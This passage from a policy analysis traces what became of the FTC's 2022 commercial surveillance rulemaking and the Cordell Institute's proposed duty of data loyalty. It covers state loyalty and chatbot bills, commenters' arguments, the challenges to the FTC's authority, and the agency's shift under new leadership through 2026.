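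State legislators have since tried to turn the idea into law. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to data loyalty* (2026), a bill Representative Monique Priestley introduced in January, follows Hartzog and Richards closely, with a separate section for each of their five contexts. It would have barred companies from using data or designing technology against the best interests of "trusting parties". A practice would fail this test if its benefits went disproportionately to the company, considering the risks to the people involved.

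The bill also contained a version of the unfairness test in a different section. Its drafters evidently did not assume that the two tests would always give the same result, and under their definition of disloyalty the results can differ. A practice that benefited users a little and the company a great deal would be disloyal, even if its benefits outweighed its harms. This counts against the Institute's claim that disloyalty and unfairness coincide.

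The bill prohibited ads based on people's activity across different companies' websites and apps, but stated that a company's advertising to its own users did not violate the duty of loyalty. The video app in the illustration would have faced direct limits, because the bill counted "attention capture" as a loss and required platforms to let users limit autoplay, notifications and time spent, with the most protective settings on by default. Companies would also have had to publish a summary of a loyalty assessment every two years. According to BillTrack50 (2026), a service that follows legislation, the bill also required assessments of algorithms that posed a consequential risk of harm, a requirement that resembles the certification the FTC had asked about. LegiScan's *VT H0812* (2026) records that the bill died in committee.

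In North Carolina, Senator Burgin applied loyalty to AI chatbots in a bill filed in March 2025, according to the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 624 (2025-2026)* (2025). A similar bill followed in 2026. The North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026) forbids a platform to process data or design chatbots in ways that "significantly conflict" with users' best interests. Its more specific duties cover four of Hartzog and Richards's contexts, omitting mediation. It also adds three duties for chatbots: responding to emergencies, disclosing that the chatbot is artificial, and preventing emotional dependence. The last applies to chatbots designed for companionship or extended human-like conversation, and requires platforms to put users' psychological well-being ahead of the platforms' interest in engagement.

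The same bill relies heavily on consent. At the start of every interaction, users must click to confirm that they understand what a chatbot is. This is far more often than Richards and Hartzog would ask for consent, and a daily user would soon click through without reading.

The Senate referred the 2026 bill to its rules committee on 4 May. Senator Batch also tried to add a chatbot loyalty duty to another bill that year through the North Carolina General Assembly's *Amendment House Bill 301* (2026), which is marked as tabled.

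States have been more willing to pass narrower chatbot laws. *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker of state bills by the advocacy group Public Citizen, listed 13 enacted measures when it was last updated on 23 June 2026. Most protect minors from what the group calls extreme harms, and a few target manipulative features. Of all the bills it lists, the tracker classifies only Burgin's from 2025 as a duty of loyalty. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorted state and federal proposals into six types. Loyalty was not one of them, although several proposals restricted emotional deception or manipulative ways of keeping users engaged. Legislators have been willing to forbid some of the conduct that Richards and Hartzog would call disloyal, mostly without adopting a general duty of loyalty.

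## What became of the rulemaking, 2022 to 2026

The Cordell Institute's filing was one of more than 1,200 responses to the FTC's notice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Record Set* summarizes 70 of the others. The Forum, which also filed comments, chose them to represent different sectors, so they show the range of opinion better than how common each view was.

The commenters came closest to agreement on data security and data minimization, the principle that companies should collect and keep only the data they need. Google and the Wikimedia Foundation pointed out that a breach does less harm when a company holds less data. Palantir, a data analytics company, noted that minimization protects people without requiring them to do anything, which is also the main attraction of replacing consent. The summary does not mention a duty of loyalty, so loyalty was evidently not a main theme, though the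 Institute may not have been the only commenter to propose it.

### Minimization as the rival to loyalty

EPIC gave the fullest statement of the alternative in *Disrupting Data Abuse* (Baumohl, Bernstein and colleagues, 2022). The paper asked the FTC to declare it unfair for a business to collect, use, keep or transfer personal data beyond what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to the primary purpose of collecting it. That purpose would have to match what consumers expect. Earlier in 2022, Consumer Reports and EPIC had argued in a joint paper that the FTC could require data minimization through an unfairness rule.

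Under EPIC's minimization rule, the FTC would ask whether a company needs the data for the service the customer requested, while under the Institute's loyalty rule it would ask whose interests the company serves when it uses the data. The two rules often lead to the same result, and the video app that studies a user's habits to delay her bedtime reminder would probably violate both. But a loan comparison site needs to know a borrower's income, so a minimization rule would let the site collect it, and a loyalty rule would do more to stop the site from ranking offers by commission. Minimization would do more to protect the friends listed in a user's uploaded address book.

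EPIC also directly addressed problems that a duty of loyalty handles badly. It wanted companies to show that an automated decision-making system was effective, accurate and free from impermissible bias before using it. It also asked for a rule against discrimination and bans on emotion recognition and on facial recognition that compares one face with many. Like the Institute, it objected to manipulative design, and it wanted the FTC to declare the practice unfair. EPIC's 224-page comments include an appendix of proposed unfairness statements, which gave the agency something close to draft rules. The Institute's abstract offers a principle for choosing among such rules.

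### The case that the FTC lacked the power

Commenters disagreed most about whether the FTC could make privacy rules at all. Most in the sample thought it had some limited authority. Civil society groups and academics tended to think it had a great deal, because Congress had written Section 5 broadly enough to cover new commercial practices. Trade associations, businesses and some politicians doubted that it had any.

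Most of the doubters relied on the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (June 2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it makes rules on questions of great economic importance. Several Republican senators argued that the FTC's rule could affect more than a tenth of the American economy, about $2.1 trillion, and that Section 18's general power to define unfair or deceptive practices was not clear enough to support it. They added that the notice had not described the area of inquiry as specifically as the FTC Act requires.

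The second objection looks weak, because the Act requires only a brief description at that stage and requires particularity only in the text of a proposed rule. The first was a serious threat, though how serious depended on what the FTC proposed. Congress expressly gave the agency power to make rules about unfair practices, and a rule against one well-documented practice would hardly have been a major question. A rule governing most uses of personal data might have been. The Institute's proposal would therefore have been much safer as a few narrow prohibitions than as a general duty of loyalty.

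The FTC had a stronger legal basis for rules on data security. Even Google told the agency that it "rests on solid ground" there, because a federal appeals court had affirmed in *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* that the FTC could treat poor security as an unfair practice. Other opponents based their objections on the unfairness test itself. The Developers Alliance, a trade group, argued that most data collection is neither unfair nor deceptive.

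The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies objected that the FTC Act never mentions discrimination and leaves unclear whether a rule would cover only intentional discrimination or also neutral practices with unequal results. Upturn, an advocacy group, replied that existing civil rights law left gaps that a rule could fill. For example, civil rights law does not cover many of the firms that sell software for screening job applicants. That gap is real, but it does not show that Congress authorized the FTC to fill it.

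Many opponents preferred to leave the whole subject to Congress. In *FTC Launches Commercial Surveillance Rulemaking*, the International Center for Law & Economics contrasted the commissioners' party-line vote with the bipartisan work on the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which Congress did not pass. This argument was stronger politically than legally, because the possibility of new legislation does not remove a power Congress has already granted the FTC.

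### Cases and narrower rules, 2022 to 2024

The university's news item had led readers to expect a decision in spring 2023, but none came. A year later, The Record's *FTC commercial surveillance rules could arrive within months, sources say* reported that two people familiar with the agency's plans expected a proposed rule soon. They said it would emphasize data security and minimization, followed by accountability for algorithms and protection of civil rights, but did not list loyalty. In September 2024, EPIC (2024) said in testimony that the rulemaking was still in progress. The FTC never published a proposed rule.

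In the meantime, the FTC brought cases. Samuel Levine, who ran its Bureau of Consumer Protection, counted five cases against companies that had shared sensitive health data for advertising, and 16 orders that required some form of data minimization. He presented these as groundwork for the rule. They could have supplied some of the evidence of prevalence that Phillips had found missing. But an order can require a company to minimize its data as a remedy without establishing that the company broke the law by collecting too much.

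The agency also made narrower rules. It published its final rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies on 1 March 2024, and later that year presented it as part of a campaign against fraud that uses artificial intelligence. In May 2024 it issued a revised Health Breach Notification Rule, which replaced a 2021 policy statement on breaches by health apps.

The best comparison is the rule on unfair or deceptive fees, which the FTC began 11 weeks after the commercial surveillance notice. The FTC's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2025) gives the dates for the fees rule.

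| Step | Fees | Commercial surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | 8 November 2022 | 22 August 2022 |
| End of comment period | 8 February 2023 | 21 November 2022 |
| Proposed rule | 9 November 2023 | None |
| Informal hearing | 24 April 2024 | None |
| Final rule | 10 January 2025 | None |

The same commissioners, using the same kind of procedure, took the fees rule from first notice to final text in 26 months. The slowness of Section 18 therefore doesn't fully explain why they proposed no rule on commercial surveillance in the 29 months before they lost control of the agency. The breadth of the surveillance rulemaking probably explains more. A hidden charge on a concert ticket is a single practice with a known dollar amount, and only 17 commenters took part in the hearing on the fees rule. Even so, the FTC had to narrow that rule from fees for goods and services in general, as proposed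 in 2023, to fees for live-event tickets and short-term lodging. Phillips's warning that nobody could work out the costs and benefits of an undefined practice looks better in hindsight than Bedoya's defence of breadth.

Khan, Levine and Stephanie Nguyen, the FTC's chief technologist under Khan, described their own work in these years in *After Notice and Choice*, a 2025 article in the Stanford Law Review. According to Angel, *After Notice and Choice* presents the agency's cases, rules and guidance as a new approach that revived its unfairness power to deal with abuses of data. Angel disputes part of this account. She finds that the change began in 2019 with Slaughter, before President Biden took office, and she gives less weight to the unfairness power and more to the FTC's interest in corporate power. On either account, the agency moved away from notice and choice in individual cases without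 making a rule that bound the whole market.

### The bill that would have ended the proceeding

Congress came close to considering an explicit end to the rulemaking. In 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee posted a discussion draft of the American Privacy Rights Act, which contained a section terminating the FTC's proceeding on the day the Act became law. The draft dated the FTC's notice 8 August 2022, two weeks too early. H.R. 8818, the version introduced in the House of Representatives, gives the correct date and contains the clause as section 121.

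The bill would have replaced the rule with a statute, so the clause was less of a threat to privacy than it sounds. The bill required data minimization. Companies could not obtain valid consent through dark patterns, and refusing consent could take no more steps than giving it. Individuals could sue over some violations. The Senate draft also let the FTC write data security regulations under the procedure most agencies use, without the extra steps of Section 18. Supporters of the Institute's filing would have gained much of what they wanted on consent, but the draft's section headings do not include a duty of loyalty, and its provisions on prices use "loyalty" only for shops' discount programmes.

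Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, noted that the bill and the FTC's proposal covered many of the same areas and argued that Congress should make the policy decisions. According to Hunton's *House Committee Postpones Markup Amid New Privacy Bill Updates* (2024), members introduced H.R. 8818 on 25 June and the House cancelled the committee session on it two days later. Congress did not make the policy decisions, so the termination clause never took effect.

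A later House bill, the *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026), has no termination section in its table of contents. It goes back to notice and choice. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data, and consumers could opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data and some automated profiling. The bill's minimization clause limits collection to what a company needs for the purposes it has disclosed, so a company could collect more by disclosing more purposes. Holyoak identified this weakness with her example of the fashion blog.

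### New control of the FTC in 2025 and 2026

President Trump made Andrew Ferguson chair of the FTC in January 2025, and Khan left the agency. In March Trump fired Slaughter and Bedoya, the other two commissioners who had voted for the notice. He told them in their termination letters that their continued service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*. The FTC Act allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, so both sued. Bedoya later dropped out of the case to look for other work.

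On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*, holding by six votes to three that the limits on removing FTC commissioners were unconstitutional. The ruling overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected the commissioners, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains.

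The dismissals probably made little difference to the rulemaking in the short term, because a Republican majority could have declined to advance it even if two Democrats objected. The ruling matters more for any attempt to revive the rulemaking. A future president could replace the commissioners at once, either to pursue a privacy rule or to stop one in progress. A Section 18 proceeding that takes more than two years would face that risk throughout.

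The White House also gained influence over the text of rules. An executive order of February 2025 requires independent agencies to submit significant proposed and final rules to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget and regulatory office. In January 2026 the FTC also sent OMB drafts of two advance notices, which come before proposed rules, on rental housing fees and automatically renewing subscriptions. In 2022, by contrast, the commissioners' vote was the decisive step in publishing the notice on commercial surveillance.

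In its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026), Ferguson's FTC describes itself as "a cop on the beat" whose job is not to write the rules for markets, and criticizes the previous administration's "overactive rulemaking". It is also rescinding a 2023 policy statement on biometric information, such as face scans, partly because it thinks companies innovated less for fear that the FTC would find a disparate impact. A commercial surveillance rule would have had to survive in court. Courts had already struck down three of the previous administration's rules that the FTC removed or reversed in February 2026: a ban on most non-compete agreements, a rule on car dealers' sales practices, and amendments on recurring subscriptions.

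The statement of priorities mentions commercial surveillance only in a footnote about public comments on deregulation. In April 2025, OMB asked the public which federal regulations the government should rescind or replace. It identified 17 comments about the FTC's rules and guides and referred them to the agency that September. The FTC lists the "Commercial Surveillance and Data Security Rule" among the subjects of those comments, although no such rule existed. The FTC says it replied to OMB directly but does not give its answer on this item. The footnote therefore shows that someone outside the agency raised the rulemaking, but not that the FTC decided to end it.

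In January 2026 Chris Mufarrige, Levine's successor at the Bureau of Consumer Protection, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among the agency's planned rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs Focus on Kids Privacy Sparing Rulemaking* (2026). A month earlier the FTC had set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant that had allegedly helped users produce false product reviews. Mufarrige's remark makes rules on automated decision-making systems, the subject of 12 of the 2022 questions, very unlikely under the present leadership. He did not rule out all rulemaking, and said the agency had other ideas.

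Those ideas have so far concerned prices. Wilson Sonsini's *Consumer Protection Update* (2026) reports that the FTC began a proceeding on rental housing fees in March 2026 and another in April on whether online grocery and food delivery services adequately inform customers of the total cost. The agency is still willing to use Section 18, but mainly to make sure customers know what they will pay. Better disclosure can work well for prices, because customers can compare them before buying, but it works much less well for data, for the reasons the critics of consent gave.

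### Whether the proceeding is still open

The FTC does not appear to have published a notice withdrawing or terminating the rulemaking. By contrast, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) abandoned a proposed rule on data brokers, companies that buy and sell personal information, in May 2025, it published a formal notice. *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2025) stated that a rule was not necessary or appropriate at the time.

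The FTC's agendas are weaker evidence. In September 2025, eight months after Ferguson took over, the agency still listed a "potential" rule on commercial surveillance among current rulemakings likely to affect small businesses and other small entities. The rule is missing from the equivalent list in the FTC's *Regulatory Agenda*, published on 14 August 2026, but this does not amount to a termination. The FTC did not list commercial surveillance under completed actions, and it also dropped its long-established rules on telemarketing, franchises, funerals and children's online privacy from the same list. However, it kept a proposed rule on earnings claims, which is also unfinished.

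Most likely, the proceeding remains formally open but the FTC has stopped working on it. Angel calls it "defunct", which describes its prospects better than its legal status. An advance notice places no duties on companies, so the agency loses little by leaving it alone. A later commission could in principle return to it and propose a rule, but it would have to update the evidence, since the comments describe the data market of 2022, and make the rule much narrower.

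### Resemblance and influence

Some of what the FTC did after 2022 resembles what the Institute requested. The agency kept using the term "commercial surveillance" until Khan left, brought cases over uses of health data that betrayed customers' trust, and imposed limits on data in its orders. Levine spoke of a "zone of privacy" that people should not have to surrender, language that Richards and Hartzog could easily have endorsed. But this doesn't show that the filing changed the agency's views. By Angel's account, the FTC had been moving in this direction since 2019, and the Institute filed its comments after the majority had adopted the term and stated its doubts about consent.

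The Institute's proposals that advanced furthest also had other supporters. Data minimization appeared in the FTC's orders, in reports of the planned rule and in the 2024 bill, but EPIC, Consumer Reports and many other commenters had also asked for it. Loyalty is the most distinctive part of the Institute's filing, so its appearance in a proposed rule would have been better evidence of the Institute's influence, but the FTC did not publish a proposed rule.

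The best documented influence is Richards and Hartzog's earlier scholarship, which the majority had already cited. An agency usually responds to the main comments when it explains a rule, and that response might have shown what the staff thought of the filing. The FTC stopped before that stage, so it never had to say whether it found the argument for loyalty persuasive.
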